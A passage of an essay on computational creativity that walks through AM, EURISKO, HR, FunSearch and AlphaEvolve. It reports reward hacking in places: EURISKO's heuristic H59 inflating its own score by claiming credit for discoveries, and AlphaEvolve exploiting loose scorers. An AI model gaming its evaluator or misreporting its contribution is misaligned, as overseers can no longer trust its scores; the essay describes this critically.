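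The result must also be valuable. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and by that standard the radio was a failure that scored well on his formula by exploiting a loophole. It became valuable when Bird and Layzell recognised it as a new kind of sensor and asked what had made it possible. They identified three conditions: the device must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed roles, and they must respond to many kinds of influence. The algorithm had no record that it had found a radio and did not go on to explore other receivers.

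An accident like this can therefore start a transformation, but Wiggins would class the radio as serendipity. Most of the credit for any change in how engineers think about sensors belongs to the people who saw the radio's value.

Boden still doubted that researchers could set out to evolve a new sensor and be confident of getting one, but an older device makes this doubt look too strong. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day he trained the dish to tell a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100. Other threads he grew could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

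Pask intended his device to develop an ear, and it did, though he did not specify how its threads should detect sound. But the device was not a computer program, and telling two tones apart falls far short of proposing a scientific idea.

Robot laboratories mostly work against Bird and Layzell's conditions. Each instrument has a fixed job, and designers try to keep out stray influences so that other scientists can repeat the results. Sparkes and colleagues suggested that a future version of Adam could recognise contaminated samples by their growth curves and discard them automatically. That would nearly always be the right decision, but Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because he noticed bacteria dying near a mould that had contaminated one of his plates.

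## AM and EURISKO: programs that add concepts and change their own heuristics

The robot laboratory Adam could gather new evidence, but it could not formulate kinds of hypotheses that its programmers had left out. Two programs by Douglas Lenat looked more promising. AM started with simple concepts about sets and added hundreds more. EURISKO could also rewrite the heuristics that guided it. Boden counted both among the few programs that transform their conceptual spaces.

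### How AM worked

Lenat wrote AM at Stanford University for his doctorate. Unlike BACON, it had no data to explain and no particular problem to solve. Lenat (1976) says AM's sole aim was to keep working on the most interesting tasks available.

AM stored each concept as a frame, which is like a form with about 25 blank slots. The slots for "set" include its definition, examples, generalizations, specializations and a numerical rating of its worth. Lenat filled in only a few slots for each starting concept. AM worked by filling in the others, which often created new concepts with blank slots of their own.

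Accounts differ on how many concepts and heuristics Lenat supplied. His thesis gives 115 starting concepts and "250" heuristics in its summary, but the appendix that prints the heuristics has 242. Boden's figures of 100 concepts and 300 heuristics seem to be loosely rounded. The concepts included sets, lists, bags (like sets, but the same item can occur more than once), operations such as union, and operations that make new operations out of old ones. Lenat wanted concepts that a child of about four might have, so he left out numbers and proof, but the heuristics were those of a sophisticated adult.

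For example, one heuristic is to try a weaker version of a test when at least ten times as many things fail it as pass it. Others are for proposing new concepts, looking for patterns in examples, or estimating how interesting a concept is.

AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks with the reasons for doing each one and a priority based on those reasons. It repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority and added any new tasks that the heuristics suggested. If a heuristic proposed a task that was already on the agenda, but for a new reason, the task's priority could go up. In one run, AM began by looking for examples of Compose, the operation of applying one operation after another, and failed to find any. This led it to look for examples of set union, where it also failed, and then for examples of sets. It found these so easily that it then defined more specialized kinds of set.

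### From sets to prime numbers

AM reached prime numbers by a series of small steps:

1. **Same length.** AM looked for things that are equal and found very few, so it tried a weaker test. A program can check whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on until both lists run out. If we delete the comparison of items, the program checks only that the lists run out together, which means that they have the same length.
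2. **Numbers.** One of the starting operations, Canonize, takes a strict test and a looser one. It looks for a standard form such that two things pass the looser test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. For "equal" and "same length", it is enough to replace every item with the same symbol. The lists (cat, dog) and (sun, moon) both become (T, T), which can serve as the number 2.
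3. **Multiplication.** Putting the bags for 2 and 3 together gives the bag for 5, which is addition. Replacing each item in the bag for 2 with the whole bag for 3 gives ((T, T, T), (T, T, T)), and removing the inner brackets gives 6. AM also reached multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. Because they all agreed, it gave multiplication a high worth.
4. **Factors.** Another starting operation inverts existing ones. The inverse of multiplication turns 12 into the bags of numbers above 1 whose product is 12, namely (12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 2, 3). The numbers in these bags, together with 1, are the divisors of 12.
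5. **Extremes.** A further heuristic suggests looking at the things for which a function gives its most extreme values. Here the function gives a number's divisors, and AM ranks the results by how many there are.

| Number | Divisors | How many? | More than any smaller number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 2 | no |
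| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 | yes |
| 7 | 1, 7 | 2 | no |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | no |
| 9 | 1, 3, 9 | 3 | no |
| 10 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 | no |
| 11 | 1, 11 | 2 | no |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 6 | yes |

The primes have the fewest divisors of any numbers except 1. The opposite extreme is numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60. Lenat called these maximally divisible and had not met them before, but the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long paper on them in 1915.

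AM also found pairs of primes that differ by two when it restricted addition to primes, so that p, q and r all had to be prime in p + q = r. Two odd primes add up to an even number greater than 2, which can't be prime, so either p or q must be 2. This leaves sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 11 = 13, in which the other two primes differ by two.

AM conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way (12 is 2 × 2 × 3), which is a basic theorem of arithmetic. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (12 is 5 + 7). This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. AM could not prove anything, so it reached both conjectures by noticing patterns in examples.

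Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in only an hour. Nearly all of this was P-creative at most. Boden also called AM "slightly H-creative" and credited it with a new theorem about maximally divisible numbers. Lenat claimed less for the program, writing that it had found no new mathematics entirely on its own, though it had inspired a little. His thesis presents the results about maximally divisible numbers as an article on a topic AM had suggested, so on his account AM deserves credit for raising the question, but much of the answer was his own work.

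### Did the program match the thesis?

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined the thesis in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). The thesis describes a very simple program that takes the top task from the agenda and applies whatever heuristics are relevant. Ritchie and Hanna argued that the real program must have been much messier and that the thesis did not show which parts mattered most. For example, the thesis states the heuristics in English, and some of them depend on vague phrases such as "structurally similar". A programmer rebuilding AM would have to define that phrase, and the definition might contain most of the program's cleverness.

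Canonize shows why this matters. Its definition is easy to follow, but finding the right standard form is hard, and AM needed that form to arrive at numbers. If Lenat wrote code that responded to any test for length by replacing items with identical symbols, he had nearly supplied the numbers himself. If the code was more general, AM deserves more credit. Boden mentions a similar complaint, that Lenat included some heuristics to make discoveries such as the primes possible.

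Critics also said that users had guided AM too much. Lenat wrote that AM made the discoveries he reported by itself while a person watched, but he acknowledged that the run he described task by task was better than average. A person also had to recognise the results, since AM's concept of a prime was a piece of code with some examples attached.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success as a demonstration but a failure of method, because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain what it got right and wrong. This is slightly unfair to Lenat, who did run some experiments. In one, he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there. It defined parallel lines and similar triangles, and found a geometrical use for Goldbach's conjecture: any angle up to 180 degrees can be made, to within a degree, by adding two angles that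 each measure a prime number of degrees (AM also allowed 0 and 1). This is decent evidence that the heuristics were not all tailored to arithmetic, but it doesn't explain how they worked, which is what Ritchie and Hanna wanted to know.

Programmers have since recovered source files for both AM and EURISKO from SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Researchers should be able to settle some of these questions by examining the code, but nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of it with the thesis.

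### Why changing LISP code produced mathematics

Lenat came to think that much of AM's success came from the programming language he had used, LISP. Each concept was defined by a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. AM made new concepts mostly by changing these programs or combining them.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gives the example of a set of sets. Its definition is a program that requires that s is a set and that every member of s is a set. If AM replaces the first "set" with "list", the result defines a list of sets, which is a sensible idea too. AM didn't need an explanation of why the change made sense. It treated the altered program as a definition and started looking for examples.

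Many basic mathematical ideas are very short programs in LISP because its designer, John McCarthy, drew on the mathematics of functions. A small change to one of these programs often produces another idea that mathematicians care about, whereas the same change in a language without this link to mathematics would usually produce rubbish. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring a space of "small LISP predicates", meaning short programs that return true or false.

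Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, published this explanation in 1984 in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, alongside Ritchie and Hanna's criticism. It makes AM look less clever, because McCarthy and the mathematicians he drew on had already done part of the work. But choosing a good language is part of doing research, and people too find ideas more easily in a notation that suits the subject. The explanation mainly moves some of the credit from the program to the people who designed its language.

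### Why AM ran dry

AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, partly because of the language its definitions were written in. A concept built from other concepts has a longer definition, and AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Suppose there are ten possible changes to try at each step. If a useful new concept is one particular change away, AM will find it quickly. But if the next one needs four particular changes in a row, there are 10,000 sequences to try, and almost none of them produce a useful concept.

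The other reason was Lenat's heuristics, which summed up experience with sets and with mathematics in general. He called heuristics "compiled hindsight", since people arrive at a good rule of thumb by looking back on what worked. Once AM reached number theory, it needed rules of thumb about numbers, and it was poor at making them. Lenat and Brown also gave this as AM's apparent ultimate limitation.

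AM defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication but dropped the concept after finding no obvious properties of it. It never mastered remainders or the idea of one number being greater than another, and number theory can't go far without them. It also produced many useless concepts, and Boden notes that its judgments of what was interesting were often wrong by human standards.

### How EURISKO rewrote its heuristics

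Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as another subject to explore. In EURISKO, which he began in 1976, each heuristic, like "set" or "prime number", is a concept with slots. One heuristic can therefore inspect another, change it, or produce a new version of it.

For several years this hardly worked. Each heuristic had an IF slot saying when to use it and a THEN slot saying what to do, and either could contain more than a page of LISP. Changing one line nearly always spoiled the rule. Lenat divided the two slots into many smaller ones. One holds a quick check of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another holds a slower check of whether it really is, and others hold separate kinds of action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce sensible heuristics, as small changes to LISP definitions had produced sensible concepts in AM.

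Lenat describes what happened to a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommends generalizing anything with such a record, so EURISKO added the task to an agenda.
2. H12's quick check joined its conditions with AND. EURISKO replaced AND with OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough.
3. The new version passed the quick check much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before.
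4. EURISKO deleted the new version. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
5. It expected most of these rules to be too extreme, so it followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it did. Two of them, one in an altered form, became permanent.

EURISKO could also add new kinds of slot. When it began designing electronic devices, the slot for a device's parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. Following a heuristic, EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other types of part. Lenat thought such changes were rare but among the most important things the program could do.

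EURISKO's record in mathematics was less impressive. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed this judgment. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic, which EURISKO learned after wasting a lot of time on factorization, was to look for a fast method of computing an inverse function before using it even once. EURISKO did not find the powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers that AM had lacked.

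Lenat had also stored the program's control code as concepts that EURISKO could edit. Whenever it did so, it introduced bugs.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO is best known for winning a national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game, in 1981 and 1982. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, and the rules took up well over a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 features, often with ten or more possible values each, so a single ship had roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

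Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of about 20 large ships to start from. The program changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and the old one, and compared the two designs. It then wrote heuristics that would have favoured the winner and used them to guide later changes. Early changes were random, but the program soon had rules favouring smaller ships, more ships and thicker armour. Its most general rule for the game was to choose a value that is nearly extreme.

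The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the opponent destroyed about 15 ships in the first exchange and lost five, leaving 81 ships against 15. The count was 70 against 11 after the second exchange and 46 against one after the fourth.

Other ideas came from accidents. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a lifeboat so small and quick that nothing could hit it. EURISKO added a rule to include one such ship, since it could hold off defeat while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. It then searched for a ship that could destroy a lifeboat, in case an opponent used one too.

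EURISKO also found loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. The program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

These were excellent searches, and they obeyed the rulebook completely. Other players jeered at the fleets, which violated their idea of a good design, but that idea belongs to T or E. Nobody had thought that a fleet of 96 small ships was illegal. After the first win, the organisers, not EURISKO, altered R, as the International Rugby Board did in Bundy's example. They banned repairs and made other changes, and EURISKO then designed a fast, unarmoured fleet that won under the new rules.

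### How much did Lenat steer?

EURISKO spent 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He put his share of the credit for the first win at about 60% and the program's at 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He also said the program had come up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them.

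The percentages are only Lenat's impression, and nobody tested how far EURISKO would get without him. But he made an important contribution by removing bad heuristics every day. AM had stopped making interesting discoveries largely because it couldn't tell promising directions from poor ones, and Lenat was helping EURISKO do this.

A heuristic called H59 showed why EURISKO needed monitoring. The program gave each heuristic a worth of up to about 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. H59 quickly reached 999, which excited Lenat and his colleagues until they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth.

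H59 did not need to understand credit to do this. EURISKO produced many rules and kept those with high scores, so once a rule that raised its own score appeared, the program was bound to keep it. Ordinary safeguards did not help, because heuristics could edit those too. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it, a precaution that also matters for present-day agents that edit their own code.

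In another incident, EURISKO produced a heuristic that rated all heuristics written by the program as terrible and directed the program to delete them. EURISKO deleted this heuristic among the first.

### A new electronic device

Lenat considered the design of three-dimensional microchips one of EURISKO's two best subjects, along with Traveller. Chips at that time were mostly flat, and engineers had little experience of stacking components, so many designs remained undiscovered. At first the program worked with the movement of charge through materials and soon rediscovered standard devices such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, thought this level too detailed, so Lenat's group switched to paths along which current can flow.

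Heuristics about symmetry then led to a device with a central channel, two metal plates, two regions doped to carry negative charge (n-regions) and two doped to carry positive charge (p-regions). The n-regions are connected if either plate has a high voltage, and the p-regions are connected if either plate has a low voltage.

| First plate | Second plate | n-regions connected? | p-regions connected? |
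|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | yes | no |
| high | low | yes | yes |
| low | high | yes | yes |
| low | low | no | yes |

The third column is the logical operation OR, and the fourth is NAND, which gives "no" only when both inputs are high. The device computes both at once, and engineers can stack copies so that neighbouring copies share parts.

Boden reports that one of EURISKO's chip designs received a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a specialist. If she is right, the design was probably H-creative. It was still a product of exploration, because it was in effect a short sentence in a language that Lenat's group had defined, with nouns for types of region and verbs for actions such as placing two regions side by side. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the program's skill was in finding those.

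### Did either program change its membership rules?

In 1994 Boden wrote that some programs can alter their own conceptual spaces "to some extent", and gave AM and EURISKO as examples. In 1998 she listed both as transformational systems, AM because it has heuristics that transform its concepts, and EURISKO because it can also transform "its own processing-style".

For AM, we first have to decide what R was. Lenat says that AM's space can be considered to be all consistent, partly completed concepts. If R allows any concept with a workable LISP definition, then it allowed prime numbers before AM started. A narrower R would allow only concepts that can be built from the 115 starting concepts using AM's operations. Prime numbers are still in this smaller space, because AM built them that way. Each new concept made the next one easier to reach. For example, once AM had defined multiplication,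 it could use it in a single step. But everything AM reached this way was already in the space.

When AM weakened equality, it dropped a constraint from only one concept. It kept equality and added "same length" beside it, and no earlier rule had forbidden a test for length. By contrast, when mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, they removed a rule that applied to every figure in the plane. Boden counts dropping a constraint as one way to change a space, and she uses "transform" for both kinds of change, which seems to be why AM is in her list.

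AM came close to a problem that called for a real transformation. It defined squaring, then inverted it to get square roots. The inverse gives 2 for 4 and 3 for 9 but nothing for 2. Mathematicians dealt with this by changing what counts as a number to include √2. AM gathered the numbers without square roots into a set and kept treating numbers as bags of identical symbols. According to Lenat, it was never close to discovering fractions, let alone irrational numbers. In Wiggins's terms this was conceptual uninspiration, and AM did not respond by changing the rule for what counts as a number.

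Lenat points out that heuristics played a different role in AM than they do in a chess program. A chess program has separate rules that define the legal moves, and its heuristics only rule out bad ones, so deleting a heuristic leaves more moves to consider. AM had no such rules. Its heuristics proposed everything it did, so deleting one left it with fewer options. One could therefore argue that AM's heuristics belonged to R as well as T, but this doesn't change the verdict on AM, because they stayed nearly the same throughout.

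Whether heuristics belong to R or T matters more for EURISKO, which did change its heuristics. If they belonged to R, the program would have transformed its space every time it wrote a useful heuristic. But then a new search method would be enough for transformation, and we could no longer distinguish the ideas that the rules permit from those that a particular creator can reach. The fleets show why this distinction is useful. A fleet of 96 ships was already legal before EURISKO had its rule about nearly extreme values, but the program was unlikely to try one. Its new heuristics changed T, so this was a T-transformation, and a much more substantial one than BACON's retrying of a formula that had worked.

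EURISKO also changed part of E. For example, it lowered the worth of energy guns after many simulations in which armour stopped them. The underlying standard in Traveller, winning battles, came from the game.

EURISKO's new kinds of slot are the best candidates for a change in R, since a slot is almost literally a dimension of a frame, but they didn't permit any design that the old description had excluded. EURISKO had sorted the contents of an existing slot under more useful headings, so a device with separate slots for gates and wires was the same device as before. Good designs and heuristics became easier to find because each piece of code was shorter.

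Boden's verdict on EURISKO is therefore understandable. She was right that it changed its own way of working, which BACON could barely do, and her scheme had no separate name for a change in T. Under Wiggins's distinction, the evidence supports the claim that EURISKO transformed its search, but not that it transformed the space of fleets, devices or mathematical ideas.

### HR: a smaller set of rules

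Simon Colton's program HR is easier to assess. He developed it with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s, and it is named after Ramanujan and his collaborator G. H. Hardy. Like AM, HR invents mathematical concepts and looks for conjectures about them, but it makes new concepts with only about ten general operations, called production rules. The same rules work in number theory, graph theory and algebra, so the complaint that a programmer tailored them to particular discoveries mostly does not apply.

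HR's best-known concept takes only a few steps:

1. Start with the relation "b divides a".
2. Count the values of b for each a, which gives the number of divisors. The number 12 has six.
3. Keep the numbers whose count of divisors is itself one of their divisors. Six divides 12, so 12 qualifies. The number 10 has four divisors, and four does not divide 10, so it fails.

The result is 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36 and so on. Colton called them refactorable numbers and later learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990, so the concept was P-creative but not H-creative. HR also conjectured, correctly, that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. A number's divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 4 for 12, except that the square root of a perfect square pairs with itself, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. An odd refactorable number has only odd divisors, and its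 count of divisors is one of them, so that count is odd and the number is a square.

Some of HR's other concepts do seem to have been new. Colton, Bundy and Walsh reported in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* (2000) that the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use, had accepted 17 sequences invented by HR. An editor's decision to accept a sequence is better evidence of value than AM's own worth numbers, though a sequence doesn't have to be very important to be accepted.

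HR's production rules are few and explicit, so we can define its space exactly as every concept they can build from the starting concepts. Refactorable numbers were in that space from the start, even though they surprised Colton. HR selected which concepts to develop, but its production rules stayed fixed while it ran. When Colton wanted kinds of concept that the rules could not build, he had to add a rule himself.

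## Search over programs with an automatic scorer

Evolutionary programs contain rules for changing their own rules, so they seem not to have the limit that fixed production rules place on HR. For this reason, Boden ranked them highly as candidates for transformation, though only "prima facie".

### Sims and Latham

Boden compares the mutations in Karl Sims's graphics program to changes in a sentence. A small mutation is like changing "The cat sat on the mat" to "The cats sat on the mat". Nesting one image-drawing program inside another makes a larger change, like turning the original sentence into a long one about a cat that somebody's aunt gave away before she went into hospital.

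Such large changes keep disrupting any style, which for Boden is a pattern that artists sustain and explore over time. Viewers who try to steer the program towards a colour or shape are soon disappointed.

The sculptor William Latham used the same technique but allowed only small mutations, such as changing a number in the image-drawing program, and ruled out nesting. The resulting images kept his recognisable style, although he said he could not have imagined them himself. Boden calls these changes relatively minor, and by her rule about tweaks they count as exploration.

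Boden suggested a compromise in which nesting happens very rarely. Small mutations would explore a style, and an occasional large one would replace it. People might still dislike the new styles, and a person would still have to judge every batch of images.

A computer can judge the results if the task has a clear test of success. Boden mentions an early program by Danny Hillis that evolved a method for sorting numbers, and she asks what would count as transformation if this did not. Wiggins's terms suggest that transformation would mean changing what counts as a sorted list or a permissible sorting procedure. Hillis's program found a better procedure but changed neither of these.

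### How FunSearch works

Random changes to ordinary code nearly always break it, as Lenat found when EURISKO first tried to edit its heuristics. A language model can make more sensible changes because it has learned from a great deal of working code. Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). It works like this:

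1. A person writes a scorer, which runs a program and gives its output a number, and a simple first program.
2. FunSearch shows a language model some of the better programs found so far, and the model writes a new version.
3. The scorer runs the new version. FunSearch discards it if it crashes or gives an invalid answer.
4. Valid programs go into a database with their scores, and the better ones seed later rounds.

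Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points that contain no line. Each point has n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a fixed procedure that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model wrote only the short function that assigns the priorities.

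Suppose the function gives top priority to every point without a 2. Three different points made only of 0s and 1s can't form a line, because a line needs all three values in any coordinate where its points differ. The procedure therefore accepts all 2ⁿ of these points and then has to reject every other point. For example, (2, 0, 0) completes a line with (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). This simple rule gives a respectable cap set, but larger ones exist.

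| Coordinates | Points available | Cap set from the "no 2s" rule | Largest known before FunSearch | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 128 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 256 | 496 | 512 |

The set of 512 points was H-creative, as far as anyone knows. Anyone can check the set directly by looking for lines, whereas Adam's hypothesis about BCY1 depends on indirect evidence.

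### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Its scorer can run for hours, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes.

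The more important difference is that AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for a mathematical object, instead of one that constructs it directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this "search mode". Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to a language model can lead to millions of quick trials. Early programs tend to make large improvements to poor solutions, while later ones make fine adjustments to good ones.

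In search mode, AlphaEvolve routinely changes the search rules T. It can also have the language model rewrite the instructions in its own prompts. EURISKO tried to improve its search in a similar way, but AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose the changes and an independent scorer to test them.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the matrices have entries a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on, and b₁₁, b₁₂ and so on, the top right entry of the answer is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets this by adding two products:

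a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The terms containing a₁₁b₂₂ cancel. Introducing them still helps because each of the two products is also used for another entry, and sharing products this way saves one multiplication overall.

A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices. Using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaTensor, found a method that takes 47, but that method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

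AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that guesses a multiplication method and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in it to reduce the error. Over 15 mutations, it added random noise, penalties for large values and a pull towards whole and half numbers, among other changes. The scorer gave higher scores to programs that found methods with fewer multiplications, and to programs that found them from more of their random starting points. It also rounded the numbers in each method to check that the method was exact.

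The reduction from 49 multiplications to 48 compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of the new method take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

### What later work did to the record

Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-multiplication procedure for 4x4 complex matrices. But *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) notes that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024, so it is doubtful that AlphaEvolve was first. Its method does differ from Kaporin's in one useful way.

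In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out a practical weakness in AlphaEvolve's method. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers the method might need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications, which is worse than Strassen's 49.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon answered this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which gives an equivalent method that uses only fractions. They changed the coordinates in which AlphaEvolve's method was written, which leaves the number of multiplications the same. The complex numbers came from how AlphaEvolve had written the method, whereas Kaporin's method can't be rewritten without them.

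Researchers have since reduced the number of other operations too. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. The usual method needs only 48 additions, so it is better for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. The new method can be better when the entries are large matrices, because multiplying those takes much more work than adding them.

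In Boden's terms, this is exploration. Mathematicians have known since Strassen's work how to describe such methods as lists of products that satisfy certain equations. A list of 48 products was always a legitimate candidate, and the difficulty was finding one that worked.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. Davis objected that they had published only the problems on which it improved the record. He also wanted to know how much human time and how many attempts the results had taken.

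Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, answered much of the first complaint by publishing results for all 67 problems they tried, failures along with successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved it on several. It did best when small improvements earned a slightly higher score, so that it always had something to build on.

One problem is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. A scorer that only counted touching cylinders would give no credit for cylinders that nearly touch. The researchers got better results from a score based on the distances between cylinders.

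AlphaEvolve also exploited loose scorers, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a curve has to stay above zero everywhere, but the scorer checks it only at certain points. A program can then score well with a curve that dips below zero between those points. The evolved radio had likewise scored well without being an oscillator. In mathematics, a stricter check usually fixes the problem, but somebody has to notice the loophole first.

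The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. In one experiment, it searched for Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In a grid with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out a number proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to do it. This was enough for it to eventually leave out that many, which is far more when q is large.

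Accounts differ on how much work users do. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examined how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The accounts may differ because some projects were harder than others. In either case, people revised E, the value rules, based on the results, and AlphaEvolve used whatever version they gave it.

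### Is all of this exploration?

There is a simple argument that AlphaEvolve's search must be exploratory in Boden's sense. A general programming language such as Python can already express every program that AlphaEvolve could ever write, so its edits search a fixed space and cannot enlarge it.

This argument would wrongly class Kekulé's discovery as exploration, because English could describe a ring of carbon atoms long before he proposed one. Boden asks which generative principles make an idea possible or impossible. The grammar of Python is not a theory of cap sets, just as the grammar of English is not a theory of chemistry, so the relevant space is the one mathematicians work in.

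The results still look exploratory when judged against that space. The definition of a cap set already allowed the 512-point set, and the definition of a Nikodym set already allowed the ones AlphaEvolve found. Georgiev and colleagues similarly think AlphaEvolve is good at finding results within reach of current mathematics that nobody has had time to work out, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

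Their work on Kakeya sets fits this description. These sets also lie in a finite grid, but must contain a line in every direction, and the aim is to make them as small as possible. For a three-dimensional grid whose side p is a prime one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, so the improvement was in the small remainder. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set matched a published one almost everywhere, though the researchers had not given it the paper.

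The best counterargument is that people have learned new principles from some of the programs. While working on cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to find smaller collections, called admissible sets, from which mathematicians can build very large cap sets. They read one of the resulting programs and noticed that it treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the collection unchanged, a symmetry that nobody had programmed FunSearch to look for.

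The researchers then had FunSearch look only for symmetric collections, an idea they could not have got from a bare list of points. This restriction made much larger collections feasible, which raised the proven lower limit on how fast the largest cap sets grow from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2202 per added coordinate.

Something similar happened with Nikodym sets in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability, and got a better result, which Tao developed in a separate paper.

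These are real contributions to how mathematicians think, but they are changes in T. Looking only at symmetric collections is a new way to search for cap sets, whose definition stayed the same. People also did the crucial work of recognising a principle and applying it elsewhere, though the systems deserve credit for producing programs from which people could learn it.

Not every record offers such a lesson. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the largest known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Davis suspected that the two earlier papers reaching 592 were more interesting, because one studied symmetries and the other extended a general optimisation method.

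### When the scorer enforces the rules

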